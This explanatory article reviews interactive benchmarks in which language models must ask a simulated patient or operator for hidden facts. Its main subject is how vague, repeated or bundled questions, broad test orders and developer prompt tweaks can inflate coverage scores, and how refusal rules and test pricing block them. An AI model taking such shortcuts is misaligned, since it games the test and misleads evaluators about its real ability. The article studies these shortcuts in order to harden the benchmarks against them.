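# Vague and Repeated Questions as Shortcuts in Language Model Benchmarks

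## Tests in which the model must ask for the facts

A benchmark is a standard test for language models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for some ability. GSM8K, for example, sets grade-school word problems (the task) and counts the answers that match the key exactly (the metric) to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning (the ability). Construct validity, a term from psychological testing, is how well the score supports claims about the ability. Vague and repeated questions threaten construct validity in benchmarks designed to measure how well a model asks questions, because a model may score well by asking them.

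Most benchmarks resemble written exams. A medical licensing question gives the patient's age, symptoms, history and test results in one paragraph. Somebody has already selected these facts, so the model only has to interpret them. In a clinic, the doctor has to work out which facts to ask for. *MTDiag* (2026), a set of diagnostic conversations for testing models, says that the history of a patient's illness "is never handed over; it is negotiated across a conversation". Interactive tests imitate this by withholding most of the facts until the model asks for them.

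### The parts of an interactive test

An interactive test starts from a hidden case, a set of facts with a known right answer. In medicine this is usually a written case history. The tested model sees only the opening, perhaps the patient's age, sex and main complaint. The information source, a program that is usually another language model, has the remaining facts and answers the tested model's questions. Researchers call this program a simulated patient, a simulated user, a gatekeeper or an oracle, depending on the setting. Each message from the tested model and the reply to it make a turn, and many designers limit the number of turns. The tested model finally gives an answer, and a grader, which may be an ordinary program or another language model, checks it.

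The same setup is used outside medicine. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests models on planning. In one task, the model gets a firm's records and must plan a morning's rides for two vehicles over the shortest total distance. An "operator" knows a few facts that are not in the records, such as that vehicle 1 must be back at the depot by 10:00. The operator may send at most 15 messages. A judge with access to every fact then checks whether the plan would work and how far it falls short of the best one.

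The disclosure rule, which sets what the information source reveals in reply to which question, also determines whether a model can get by without skill. *Interactive Benchmarks* (Yue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a very strict rule. The tested model has 20 rounds to explain a short, seemingly paradoxical story, and the judge, which has the explanation, answers each question only with "yes", "no", "both" or "irrelevant".

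A simulated patient that talks in sentences needs more than four words, so its disclosure rule has to distinguish between kinds of question. A specific question names the information sought ("When does vehicle 1 have to be back?"). A vague question names no symptom, test, value or topic ("Is there anything else?"). A bundled question combines several specific questions in one message. Tang and colleagues let their simulated operator answer only questions about a specific object, because otherwise the tested model could ask "any other constraints?" and receive every hidden fact at once. The operator also asks for something more specific when one message covers more than three objects. A refusal rule is a disclosure rule that answers a vague question only with a request to be more specific. The State Aware Patient Simulator, a simulated patient for testing medical models, also follows one.

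### Why researchers built them

By late 2023, GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could correctly diagnose about four in five written cases when given four answers to choose from. In *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models* (2025), Johri, Jeong and colleagues built a test called CRAFT-MD to find out whether that accuracy would carry over to a consultation. They took 2,000 written cases, 1,800 of them from a collection of US licensing exam questions, and presented each in two ways. In the first, the tested model read the whole case. In the second, another language model was given the case and played the patient, and the tested model had to interview it.

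The simulated patient's instructions included the line "Do not reveal more information than what the question asks" and limited each answer to one sentence. The tested model's instructions were to ask one question at a time, without repeating any, until it was fully confident. CRAFT-MD set no fixed turn limit. A conversation ended when the tested model gave a final diagnosis or sent a message without a question mark.

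GPT-4's accuracy on the four-choice questions fell from 0.820 with the written case to 0.627 in conversation. Without answer choices, it fell from 0.486 to 0.264. GPT-3.5 and Mistral-v2-7b, two weaker models, lost about as much accuracy as GPT-4 on the four-choice questions.

These models are all long out of date, but two further conditions in the experiment show where the loss came from. When GPT-4 had only the patient's opening statement and could ask nothing, it still scored 0.520, so asking questions raised its score by about 11 percentage points. When a second model rewrote the patient's replies as a single paragraph, GPT-4 scored 0.669. About 4 of the 19 lost points therefore came from having the facts scattered over a dialogue. Most of the other 15 probably came from facts that GPT-4 never obtained, though the rewriting may have lost some information too. Dermatologists who read a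 sample of the skin-disease conversations judged that GPT-4 had gathered a complete relevant history in 71% of those it conducted.

*MEDIQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) broke each patient record into single facts and had a simulated patient answer questions by selecting the facts that fitted them. Models that could ask questions scored on average 11.3% lower, in relative terms, than the same models answering directly from the same opening information, and in most cases they asked nothing.

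A model may score lower in conversation than on a written case for reasons other than failing to ask for the facts. *CLIMB* (2026), a benchmark for patients with several diseases at once, warns that turning a case into a dialogue can change the task even when the clinical content stays the same. It therefore keeps the case, the list of candidate diagnoses and the scoring identical in both versions.

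*Hx2Dx* (2026), another diagnostic test, measures the effect of asking more directly. It gave every model the evidence that the best interviewer among them had collected. The weaker models recovered up to three quarters of the performance they had lost in conversation, and the gap between the best and worst model shrank from 32.5 to 11.4 points. Much of the difference between the models therefore came from the evidence they had collected.

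Newer models still do worse when they have to ask for the facts. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), a medical test with a limit of 20 turns, models were 13 to 39 points less accurate in conversation than when they worked from the written record. Tang and colleagues tested four models released well after CRAFT-MD, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. The models' first plans were unworkable on 58% to 98% of the tasks when they had to ask for the missing facts, compared with 5% to 28% when they were given every fact.

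### Shortcuts, reward hacking and benchmark gaming

If so much of the score depends on obtaining facts, a model can gain a lot from any easy way of obtaining them. A shortcut is a way of scoring well without using the ability the test should measure. The term comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which applies it to decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. The paper recounts a story about rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in the color of its walls, although rats have poor color vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and their apparent ability to distinguish the colors disappeared once the experimenters controlled for odor.

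A language model can take a shortcut without intending to cheat. A model that asks "Is there anything else?" may simply be copying the way doctors talk in its training text, but if the simulated patient responds by reciting the whole case, the score is still misleading. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written by Hamin and Edelman for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, defines cheating without requiring intent. Under its definition, a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the designers implemented it, in a way that spoils the measurement. Further guidance from NIST, the standards agency to which the center belongs, explicitly states that validity depends on the evaluator's intent, not the model's.

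*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does assess the model's conduct, by counting specific forbidden acts. In one task, a model has to work out from visual clues where a photograph was taken, while a planted hint points to a file with the coordinates. The model counts as cheating only if it tries to read the file, not if it just notices the hint. A measure like this would not count a vague question to a talkative simulated patient, because asking it breaks no expectation of honest work.

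Reward hacking means raising the score or the training reward in ways the designers did not intend. The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and the training procedure strengthens whatever earned a reward. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, uses it for both exploiting visible test cases and tampering with the software that runs the test. Using vague questions as a shortcut is similar but milder. It becomes more serious when the score also serves as a training reward, because training can then turn an occasional habit into regular behavior.

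Benchmark gaming means raising a published benchmark result without a matching gain in ability, and in interactive tests the developer may be responsible. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) distinguishes exploits that a model finds with ordinary access to the test from cases in which the developer deliberately leaks the answers to the model. A developer could game an interactive test without leaking anything, by adding one line to the model's instructions that tells it to open every interview with a broad question.

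### An invented example

Suppose a case has 20 hidden facts, and the tested model has 6 turns before it must give its final answer. Coverage is the share of the hidden facts it has obtained by then.

A skilled model asks one specific question per turn. On average, half of its questions reveal one fact each, and the other half reveal nothing because the case has no entry on the point. Over six questions, it can expect to learn 3 facts, a coverage of 15%. If each question has an independent even chance of success, all six succeed one time in 64, and the model still learns only 6 facts, a coverage of 30%.

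An unskilled model asks "Anything else?" every turn, and the simulated patient gives 4 new facts per reply. After 5 turns, with one turn left, the model has all 20 facts. It reaches 100% coverage without showing any medical judgment.

The designers now add a refusal rule. When the model asks the vague question, it gets a request to be more specific instead of any facts, however often it repeats the question.

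| | Vague questions get 4 facts | Refusal rule |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled model (specific questions) | 3 facts expected, 15% | 3 facts expected, 15% |
| Unskilled model ("Anything else?") | 20 facts, 100% | 0 facts, 0% |

The skilled model's result does not change, and the ranking reverses. A much less talkative simulated patient would cause the same problem. The skilled model gains half a fact per turn on average, so a vague question is the better choice if it yields more than that. If each vague question yielded one fact, the unskilled model would get 6 facts, twice what the skilled model can expect.

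A refusal rule does not stop repetition. Suppose a third model reads specific questions off a long checklist, and only one in ten reveals a fact. It would uncover an average of 0.6 facts in 6 turns, but all 20 in 200 turns, so without a turn limit its coverage would look as high as any other model's. The model could get around a turn limit by putting ten questions in each message. If every message got a full reply, it would get through 60 questions in 6 turns and uncover an average of 6 facts, again twice the skilled model's total. A test with a turn limit therefore also needs to cap how many questions the model may ask in one message.

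High coverage does not guarantee a correct final answer. Once the unskilled model has all 20 facts, it is in effect taking a written exam, which it can still fail. GPT-4 had the complete case in the first condition of CRAFT-MD and still got 18% of the four-choice questions wrong. Some facts also matter more than others. If two of the 20 settle the diagnosis, a model that has those two and one other can be right with 15% coverage, while a model with the other 18 must guess despite having 90% coverage.

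Results from real tests fit this. In *MedRoundsQA*, the model Kimi-K2.5 obtained 14% of the information on the checklist but had the best accuracy in conversation, 42%. HuatuoGPT, a medical model, obtained 37% of the information and had an accuracy of 36%. The two may differ in medical knowledge as well as in how they ask, so the comparison is suggestive at most.

Tang and colleagues test this more cleanly by pairing facts that change the best plan with similar-sounding facts that don't. In one pair, vehicle 1 must return by 10:00, which changes the plan, and vehicle 2 must return by 10:40, which doesn't. The three models that regularly asked questions obtained 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of the others, a weak preference for the facts that mattered. On 17 larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked roughly 11 questions per task but obtained only 37% of the facts that mattered.

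A model can also answer correctly with almost no coverage. GPT-4 scored 0.520 on four-choice questions from the opening statement alone, before asking anything. In such a test, a refusal rule may reverse the ranking of models by coverage but barely change their ranking by accuracy. Yue and colleagues checked whether models could succeed without asking questions by having six of them explain the puzzle stories without asking any, and all six scored 0%.

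## A simulated patient that asks the doctor to be more specific

In *Automatic Interactive Evaluation for Large Language Models with State Aware Patient Simulator*, Liao, Meng and colleagues (2024) describe a test in which the tested model plays a doctor and the simulator answers from a patient's record. In their experiments, the doctor model could get more information out of the patient "by repeatedly asking vague questions". They therefore made the patient respond to vague questions by asking the doctor to be more specific, both to encourage specific, professional questions and to prevent models from "taking shortcuts within the framework". Elsewhere in the paper, they justify the rule as a way to filter out the long, unhelpful messages that models often produced.

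The simulated patient in CRAFT-MD was given the whole case and told not to reveal more than the question asked for. Liao and colleagues found it hard to control a patient precisely by instruction alone. *LLMs Can Simulate Standardized Patients via Agent Coevolution* (Du, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) later reported the same problem with a simulated patient for training human doctors. The patient was told not to answer requests such as "Please tell me your medical condition", but it often gave a detailed description anyway. Liao and colleagues' simulator instead classifies the doctor's message before it writes a reply, and the classification determines how much of the record the reply can draw on.

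### Ten types of message

Besides asking questions, the tested model may greet the patient, recommend a scan or tell the patient to open their mouth. Liao and colleagues sorted what doctor models did in preliminary experiments into ten types and specified a reply for each. They call a question an "inquiry" and a vague question an "ambiguous inquiry".

| Message from the tested model | Required reply |
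|---|---|
| Opening | A brief account of the main symptoms and concerns |
| Effective inquiry (specific, and the record has the answer) | The matching part of the record |
| Ineffective inquiry (specific, but the record has no answer) | A denial or an expression of uncertainty |
| Ambiguous inquiry (no specific focus) | A request to ask more specifically |
| Effective advice (a specific test or treatment, with a result in the record) | The result |
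| Ineffective advice (specific, but with no result in the record) | A negative answer |
| Ambiguous advice (no specific test or treatment) | A request for specifics |
| Demand (a physical action, such as lying on one side) | A refusal and a reminder that the consultation is online |
| Other topic (hobbies, movies, food) | A return to the patient's symptoms |
| Conclusion | None |

Advice is on the list because a simulated consultation cannot include a real scan. If the doctor recommends an MRI and the record contains an MRI result, the patient reports it, so recommending a test is another way of asking a question. Advice therefore needs its own refusal rule, or a model could replace "Is there anything else?" with "You should have some tests done" and receive the results.

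A "no" and a request to make a vague question more specific look similar, and both use up one of the doctor's turns, but only the "no" tells the doctor something about the patient. If the doctor asks about chest pain and the patient says "no", the doctor can rule out that symptom.

### From message to reply

In Liao and colleagues' system, a language model called the state tracker does the classification in up to three steps. A separate component, the response generator, then writes the reply.

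1. The tracker sorts the message into inquiry, advice, demand, other topic or conclusion. The opening needs no sorting, because it always comes first. The designers restrict the tracker's output to the letter of one category, and its prompt offers some rough cues: a question mark usually means an inquiry, and the word "suggestion" means advice.
2. If the message is an inquiry or advice, the tracker decides whether it is specific or ambiguous. It uses one definition for inquiries and another for advice.
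3. If the message is specific, the tracker searches the patient's record for an answer. It either copies out the relevant text or reports that the record has none.
4. The response generator writes the patient's reply. It receives the instruction for that type of message, the conversation so far and any text copied out in step 3.

After the consultation starts, new facts reach the response generator only through step 3. A vague question stops at step 2, so the generator has nothing new to reveal, however often the doctor repeats the question. At worst, it repeats itself or makes something up. If the tracker classifies the question correctly, this is much more reliable than telling a model that has the whole record to withhold most of it.

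PatientHub's *SAPS*, a page about a re-implementation of the simulator in a software toolkit, includes a sample record. The patient is a 62-year-old woman who had surgery on her soft palate three years earlier. Her record contains physical examination findings, two sets of blood results and a tissue examination that found tumor in a lymph node. If the doctor asks, "What else can you tell me?", the tracker should label the question an inquiry, then ambiguous, and the patient asks for something more specific. A question about chest pain is specific, but the record does not mention any, so the patient denies it or expresses uncertainty. "What did your blood tests show?" is also specific, and the record contains the answer, so the patient can report nine values, from the white cell count to serum chloride.

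That last reply is appropriate, since a real doctor would also see the whole panel. But it shows that the rule restricts the wording of questions but doesn't limit how much an answer contains.

### What counts as specific

Step 2 defines ambiguous questions as those "without any specific information direction", such as "Where do you feel uncomfortable?" To count as specific, a question about symptoms must mention a body part, symptom, sensation or situation. A question about results must mention a body part, an examination or an abnormality.

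The definition makes two exceptions. Questions about medical history, family history, chronic illnesses or past surgery always count as specific. So does any question containing a word such as "this" or "these", because the word presumably refers to something mentioned earlier.

"Please describe your medical history" therefore passes, although it is extremely broad. Du and colleagues put this request to an early version of their own patient. The reply described two weeks of ringing in the left ear, listed half a dozen symptoms the patient did not have, and gave the mass found on a head scan, the biopsy result and the name of the cancer. The State Aware Patient Simulator might release less, because step 3 tells the tracker to leave out irrelevant text. But much of a hospital record could count as medical history, and the tracker would have to decide where history ends. The exception for "this"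 and "these" is also easy to satisfy. Read literally, it would let through "Is there anything else you can tell me about all this?"

Bundled questions also count as specific, because the tracker gives the whole message a single label. The definition for advice explicitly requires only one specific item, so a doctor that recommends blood tests, an X-ray, an MRI and a biopsy in one sentence can receive all four results. Liao and colleagues limit the length of the conversation but describe no cap on the number of questions in a message.

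Bundling may have affected the coverage scores. On the hospital cases, the three models with the longest average messages also had the three highest coverage scores. The pattern was weaker on a second set of cases, where the model with the longest messages came fourth of seven in coverage. Longer messages may simply be more detailed, so the figures do not show that any model gained from bundling.

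The exception for medical history is easy to defend, because taking a history is a routine part of a doctor's work and broad questions have a proper place in real consultations. Du and colleagues define unacceptable questions differently. They call requests "cheat questions" if they are vague or ask outright for the diagnosis, and their list includes "What tests have you undergone, and what were the results?" They had the opposite problem, because their patient answered these questions even when instructed not to. To fix this, they built a library of good replies from practice conversations. When a new question arrives, the patient retrieves the most similar examples and imitates them.

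This worked well by their own measure, in which people with medical training compared pairs of replies to cheat questions. The judges preferred the patient with the library in 86% of comparisons with a patient that had only a prompt to reason step by step, and preferred the simpler patient in 0.2%. Against a patient with two sample answers in its prompt, the figures were 51% and 10%. The rest were ties. But when a doctor asked the patient with the library to describe its medical history, it replied that it could not remember its medical records and had a headache. It avoided leaking information by not answering a question that any doctor might reasonably ask.

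### Testing the patient

Liao and colleagues tested the simulator before using it to test doctors. They had GPT-4 play both doctor and patient in 50 real hospital cases, for ten rounds per case, producing questions of each preset type. Human reviewers then corrected the answers and the type labels. This gave the team 4,000 test questions, each with a known type and a reference answer, which they put to several simulators and to people playing the patient.

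They scored the replies on six metrics, including Accurate, Honest, Focus and Guidance. Accurate uses shared words to measure how much of the relevant passage from the record appears in the reply. Honest measures whether the patient says no, or something similar, when the record has no answer. Focus measures whether the patient brings the doctor back to the consultation after an irrelevant remark or an impossible demand. Guidance measures whether the patient asks for more detail after a vague question.

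Passive and Cautious measure over-disclosure. Passive applies when the doctor has asked a specific question that the record answers. It compares the reply with the whole record and with the passage that the question called for:

$$\text{surplus} = \text{overlap}(\text{reply}, \text{whole record}) - \text{overlap}(\text{reply}, \text{relevant passage})$$

If the doctor asks about fever and the patient mentions only the fever, the surplus should be small. It grows if the patient adds a cough and a recent operation. The published Passive scores are hard to interpret because, according to the paper's text, a lower score means a more talkative patient, but the printed formula implies the opposite.

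Cautious applies when the doctor asks for something specific that is not in the record. The right reply contains no facts about the patient, so any fact it does contain is a leak.

Neither Passive nor Cautious covers replies to vague questions, which were the reason for the refusal rule. Only Guidance does, and it only checks for certain keywords. A patient that replied, "Could you be more specific? I also have a cough, a fever and a lump in my neck" could get full marks for Guidance, and neither Passive nor Cautious would detect the leak. Such a reply is unlikely because the design should keep those facts from the response generator. The weak point is the tracker. If it mistakes a vague question for a specific one, the question goes on to step 3 and can release part of the record.

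Liao and colleagues found the tracker's labels slightly less accurate than those of human participants, a difference they consider acceptable. Overall, the simulator behaved more like the human role-players than the other simulators did, and it outperformed plain GPT-4 on all six metrics. Its scores also varied less from round to round than the human participants' did.

### Testing the doctors

To test models as doctors, Liao and colleagues used 50 other hospital cases and 150 cases from medical exam questions. Each model interviewed the simulated patient for a preset number of rounds and then chose a diagnosis from a list. For the hospital cases, GPT-4 wrote four plausible wrong answers to go with the right one, so guessing would score about 20%.

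The specificity score is the share of a model's questions that the tracker labels specific. Coverage is the share of the patient's information that the model obtains, counting only replies to effective inquiries and effective advice. If the patient revealed information in reply to a vague question, coverage would not rise, but the tested model could still use the reply in its diagnosis. The diagnosis score is therefore protected from vague questions only if the patient follows the refusal rule.

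The table gives both sets of results as percentages. ChatGPT is the GPT-3.5 version, and the five models other than ChatGPT and GPT-4 come from Chinese developers.

| Model | Specific questions, hospital | Coverage, hospital | Diagnosis, hospital | Specific questions, exam | Coverage, exam | Diagnosis, exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 90.6 | 38.7 | 64.0 | 92.0 | 33.9 | 53.3 |
| ChatGPT | 82.4 | 31.3 | 60.0 | 85.3 | 27.1 | 41.3 |
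| QianWen | 94.3 | 33.8 | 56.0 | 91.8 | 31.3 | 30.7 |
| ChatGLM3 | 72.3 | 25.6 | 48.0 | 68.6 | 28.0 | 30.7 |
| BaiChuan | 62.5 | 23.8 | 44.0 | 67.7 | 21.2 | 30.0 |
| InternLM | 49.8 | 22.4 | 38.0 | 54.0 | 15.4 | 30.0 |
| XingHuo | 76.6 | 34.3 | 34.0 | 77.3 | 28.1 | 15.3 |

These models date from around 2023, so their scores don't show what current models can do. The scores are still useful for understanding how the parts of the test relate to each other.

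On the hospital cases, GPT-4 asked mostly specific questions, while InternLM asked vague ones about half the time. GPT-4 also obtained more of the record and made more correct diagnoses. But only 22.5% of GPT-4's questions found something in the record, and roughly two thirds were specific questions about things not in it. The incentive to take the shortcut is therefore stronger than in the invented example, where half of the skilled model's questions succeeded. At GPT-4's success rate, a vague question would be the better choice if it obtained just a quarter as much information as a successful specific one.

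As in *MedRoundsQA*, higher coverage did not always mean more accurate diagnosis. XingHuo had the second-highest coverage on the hospital cases but the worst diagnosis score. On the exam cases, QianWen obtained twice as much of the record as InternLM, but their diagnosis scores were almost identical. Liao and colleagues saw a closer link between coverage and diagnosis in the stronger models, GPT-4 and QianWen. A few weaker models did better on some groups of exam cases after an interview than with the complete record. On the cases from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, ChatGLM3 scored 37% after an interview and 27% with the complete record. With 150 cases divided among five sources, that gap may amount to about three patients.

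Liao and colleagues found that the hospital records contain the diagnosis itself, while the exam cases require the model to work it out. A talkative patient could therefore reveal the answer in the hospital cases. The definition of a specific question does not prevent this, because it doesn't exclude questions about what previous doctors concluded. Du and colleagues told their patient to refuse such questions.

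Human judgments gave some support to the specificity score. Medical students, judging as doctors, and members of the public, judging as patients, compared interviews of the same case by different models. Among the automatic scores, varied wording correlated most strongly with their preferences, followed by the share of specific questions and advice, while diagnostic accuracy correlated most weakly. The judges liked QianWen's interviews best, and QianWen also had the highest share of specific questions on the hospital cases. However, the correlations were fairly low overall, and people may simply prefer the style of a specific question.

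### What the experiment leaves out

Liao and colleagues give the observation that led to the rule only one sentence, in their description of the method. They do not report how much extra information the vague questions obtained before the rule, which models asked them, or how much they raised any score. They also did not run the same doctors against the same patient without the rule.

The missing run matters because the rule itself helps produce the pattern in the table. The three models with the lowest specificity on the hospital cases also had the lowest coverage, in the same order. Vague questioners may be poor interviewers, but a vague question also gets no facts under the rule, so a model that asks many of them will almost inevitably have low coverage. Without the rule, InternLM might have stayed at the bottom or moved up past GPT-4, and the published results don't show which.

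The same problem affects the most interesting finding about behavior. On the exam cases, many of the models' early questions were vague. As the consultation went on, the stronger models quickly asked fewer vague questions, while the weaker ones improved but kept asking some. Liao and colleagues attribute the change to feedback from the patient. It is plausible that models become more specific when told to, and that stronger models respond faster. But questions tend to become more specific during an interview anyway, because a doctor who knows nothing has little to be specific about, and after a few replies there are symptoms to follow up. Testing the models with a simulated patient that answers vague questions would show how much of the change happens without feedback.

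If the feedback does work, it changes what the test measures. A model that opens with a vague question, receives a complaint and then asks precise questions has shown that it can respond to feedback, which a real patient might not give. The penalty for the vague question is also modest, since it used up one turn in hospital interviews that averaged about nine.

### Later simulated patients

Oversharing is still among the most frequent faults of simulated patients, according to *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (2026). Several later designs also withhold facts from a doctor who asks too broadly, but their patients respond in other ways.

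In *The Dialogue That Heals* (2025), the simulated patient answers a general question about symptoms with only its main complaint, leaving out the duration, location and severity. Repeating the question should reveal nothing more. In *Active Evidence-Seeking and Diagnostic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), the patient gives its basic details and main complaint however the doctor begins, so a vague opening question reveals as much as a precise one.

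*DIPSY* (2026), a test of psychiatric interviewing, handles vague questions without having to define vagueness. Its simulator tries to match each question to an item in the patient's hidden profile. If it finds no match, the patient expresses uncertainty or says the thing asked about is absent. A vague question should therefore match nothing and obtain no facts. But the patient does not ask for clarification, and its reply could mislead. A doctor who asks "Is anything else bothering you?" may hear "no" even though the profile contains several more symptoms.

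## A gatekeeper that refuses broad requests and a price on every test

A doctor model that asks the State Aware Patient Simulator a vague question uses up one turn. Microsoft's Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark, or SDBench, also refuses vague requests, and it adds up what the patient's tests would cost. Nori, Daswani and colleagues built it from 304 cases that the New England Journal of Medicine published between 2017 and 2025 (*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, 2025). The journal chooses these cases because they are difficult and instructive. Each runs to several pages, but the tested model starts with only two or three sentences.

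At each turn, the model can ask questions, order tests or commit to a final diagnosis. A second language model, called the Gatekeeper (OpenAI's o4-mini), answers the model's requests from the case file. Once the model commits, a Judge (OpenAI's o3) compares its diagnosis with the published one, and a cost estimator calculates the total cost. Each model's two results are the share of cases it diagnosed correctly and its average cost per case.

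### The Gatekeeper's rules

The Gatekeeper has the full case file, including the diagnosis. Physicians devised its rules:

- It refuses vague or overly broad requests.
- The model must name each test exactly. "CBC", the abbreviation for a complete blood count, is acceptable, but "blood work" is not.
- It withholds scans until the model orders them.
- It reports findings without interpreting them and gives no hints or diagnostic impressions.
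- If a finding would settle the diagnosis on its own, the Gatekeeper reveals it only when the model requests the exact test that confirms it.

Without the last rule, the Gatekeeper could respond to a model's request for a routine scan by mentioning a biopsy that the real doctors performed a week later. The rules cover more situations than those of the State Aware Patient Simulator, but they depend on the Gatekeeper to withhold information, because it has access to the whole file when it writes each reply.

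### Why "Not Available" gave too much away

In pilot studies, physicians and models often asked for information that the published case did not contain, such as the result of a test that nobody ran. The Gatekeeper at first answered these requests with "Not Available", which implied that the real doctors had not checked and that the model was probably on the wrong track. This reply also discouraged reasonable lines of inquiry that the real doctors happened not to follow.

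Some invented numbers show how much a model could learn this way. Suppose it considers disease A 50% likely and orders the standard test for it. If the patient has A, the published case includes that test 90% of the time. If the patient has something else, the case includes it 30% of the time. The model therefore sees "Not Available" 10% of the time when the patient has A and 70% of the time otherwise. After seeing it, the model should lower its estimate for A to

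$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.7} = 12.5\%$$

The model has learned almost as much as it might from a negative result, without learning anything about the patient.

Nori and colleagues therefore had the Gatekeeper invent a result whenever the file had none. The invented results must fit the rest of the case, and the tested model cannot tell them from real ones. Nori and colleagues published a transcript of a case from June 2025 in which the doctor is MAI-DxO, Microsoft's own diagnostic system. The transcript labels 12 of the Gatekeeper's 21 answers as invented.

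### Whether the Gatekeeper leaks the diagnosis

Inventing test results creates a new risk. The Gatekeeper has access to the diagnosis, so it may invent results typical of the disease, even though real patients don't always have the typical signs. In the transcript, MAI-DxO identified Erdheim-Chester disease as a possible diagnosis. In this rare disorder, immune cells called histiocytes build up in tissues. Before ordering a biopsy and X-rays of the leg bones, MAI-DxO wrote down what each would typically show in that disease, and the results the Gatekeeper invented matched the typical pattern. The diagnosis was correct, and a genuine genetic result from the case file supported it.

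Nori and colleagues had physicians review 508 of the Gatekeeper's replies, both real and invented. The reviewers looked for clues to the diagnosis, results of tests that nobody had ordered, interpretations, and decisive findings that came too early. They flagged eight replies (1.6%) and, after discussing them, agreed that none had leaked the diagnosis. This is good evidence against obvious leaks but weaker evidence against subtle ones, since a series of invented results can favor the right diagnosis even if no single reply reveals it. The review also provides little evidence about the refusal rule, because the listed faults do not include answering a vague question, and the paper does not report how often the Gatekeeper refused one.

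Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, looked for subtle leaks by having several models invent laboratory results for real emergency patients, with and without the diagnosis in the prompt. They then measured how well a classifier trained on real results could guess the diagnosis from the invented ones. Telling the models the diagnosis raised the classifier's accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points. Results from gatekeepers like SDBench's retained between 16% and 62% of the diagnostic signal in real results, depending on the gatekeeper and the classifier.

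But the gatekeepers did make patients more typical. Zhu and colleagues looked at real test results that were normal even though the patient's disease usually makes them abnormal. A gatekeeper with the patient's history and diagnosis changed 61% of these to the typical abnormal result, compared with 39% when it had only the patient's sex and main complaint. This may have helped one of the tested models. In 175 cases of diseases that doctors usually identify from blood and urine tests, that model's five best guesses included the right diagnosis 9 percentage points more often when the gatekeeper had the full information (margin of error about 2 to 17 points). Zhu and colleagues call this analysis exploratory. They did not test o4-mini or any invented scans or biopsies. They suspect the scans and biopsies could reveal more about the diagnosis because they are written in free text.

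They found a much larger effect in the text that the tested model reads at the start. Four models diagnosed 25.4% of patients correctly from information recorded on arrival at the hospital, but 39.7% from summaries that a language model wrote in the style of a benchmark. Some of the extra information may be history that a doctor could have obtained at the bedside, so the gap is an upper limit on the effect of hindsight.

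The opening of the June 2025 case in SDBench mentions thickened soft tissue at the back of the abdomen, in the chest and around the heart and blood vessels. The model reads this before it has ordered a scan, so no disclosure rule can keep these findings from the model.

### Cost as a second guard

The refusal rule still lets a model order fifty tests, as long as it names each one. Nori and colleagues put a price on every test partly to deter models from ordering scans and biopsies indiscriminately. A language model translates each order into standard billing codes, and the cost estimator looks up their prices in a large US health system's 2023 price list.

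| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO on a budget | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The physicians worked on only the 56 newest cases, while the other figures cover all 304.

The cost column shows that o3 spent 2.6 times as much as the physicians to reach its accuracy. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Cheng, 2026) describes a similar result from a study of 200 cases, in which the tests and referrals that language models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as the physicians' choices.

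MAI-DxO is a set of instructions that makes one language model, o3 in the table, play a panel of five doctors. The first ranks the likely diagnoses, the second chooses up to three tests per round, the third argues against the leading diagnosis, the fourth looks for cheaper alternatives, and the fifth checks the panel's work for errors. When given a budget, the panel was about as accurate as plain o3 at less than a third of the cost.

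In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. o3 on its own suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests, and the patient admitted drinking it. MAI-DxO then confirmed this with tests and reached the right diagnosis at a cost of $795.

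However, a price can deter only a model that knows about it. The prompt for plain o3 did not mention cost and included the instruction to "ask for enough questions and tests to reach a diagnosis", so its bill shows how much it spends when it isn't asked to economize. Some of MAI-DxO's savings may therefore come from an instruction to save money, and running plain o3 with that instruction would have shown how much.

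The bill also does not affect the accuracy score, so a model can still raise its accuracy by ordering every test. Readers need to see accuracy and cost for the same version of the system. King and Nori (2025) wrote in Microsoft's announcement, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed up to 85% of the cases, over four times the physicians' rate, and was also more cost-effective. The version that reached 85% cost more than twice as much per case as the physicians. It was cheaper only per correct diagnosis, at about $8,400 compared with $14,900.

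### Questions at no extra charge

The estimator charges $300 for a visit to the doctor, which covers every question the model asks before it orders a test. In the invented example, a model that read questions off a checklist needed 200 of them to uncover all 20 facts. In SDBench, it could ask all 200 in one $300 visit, about a tenth of what the physicians spent on an average case. If the model asks more questions after a test, the estimator charges for another visit. The cheapest strategy is therefore to ask everything first, although the benchmark aims to test whether a model can let each result guide its next step.

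The refusal rule should at least force these free questions to be specific, but the standard prompt for the tested models gives "What are your symptoms?" as a sample question. Its other sample question, which asks for the patient's medical history, is almost as broad. Only the sample tests, "CBC" and "Chest X-ray", are specific. Either the prompt leads models to ask questions that the Gatekeeper will refuse, or the Gatekeeper applies its rule less strictly than described.

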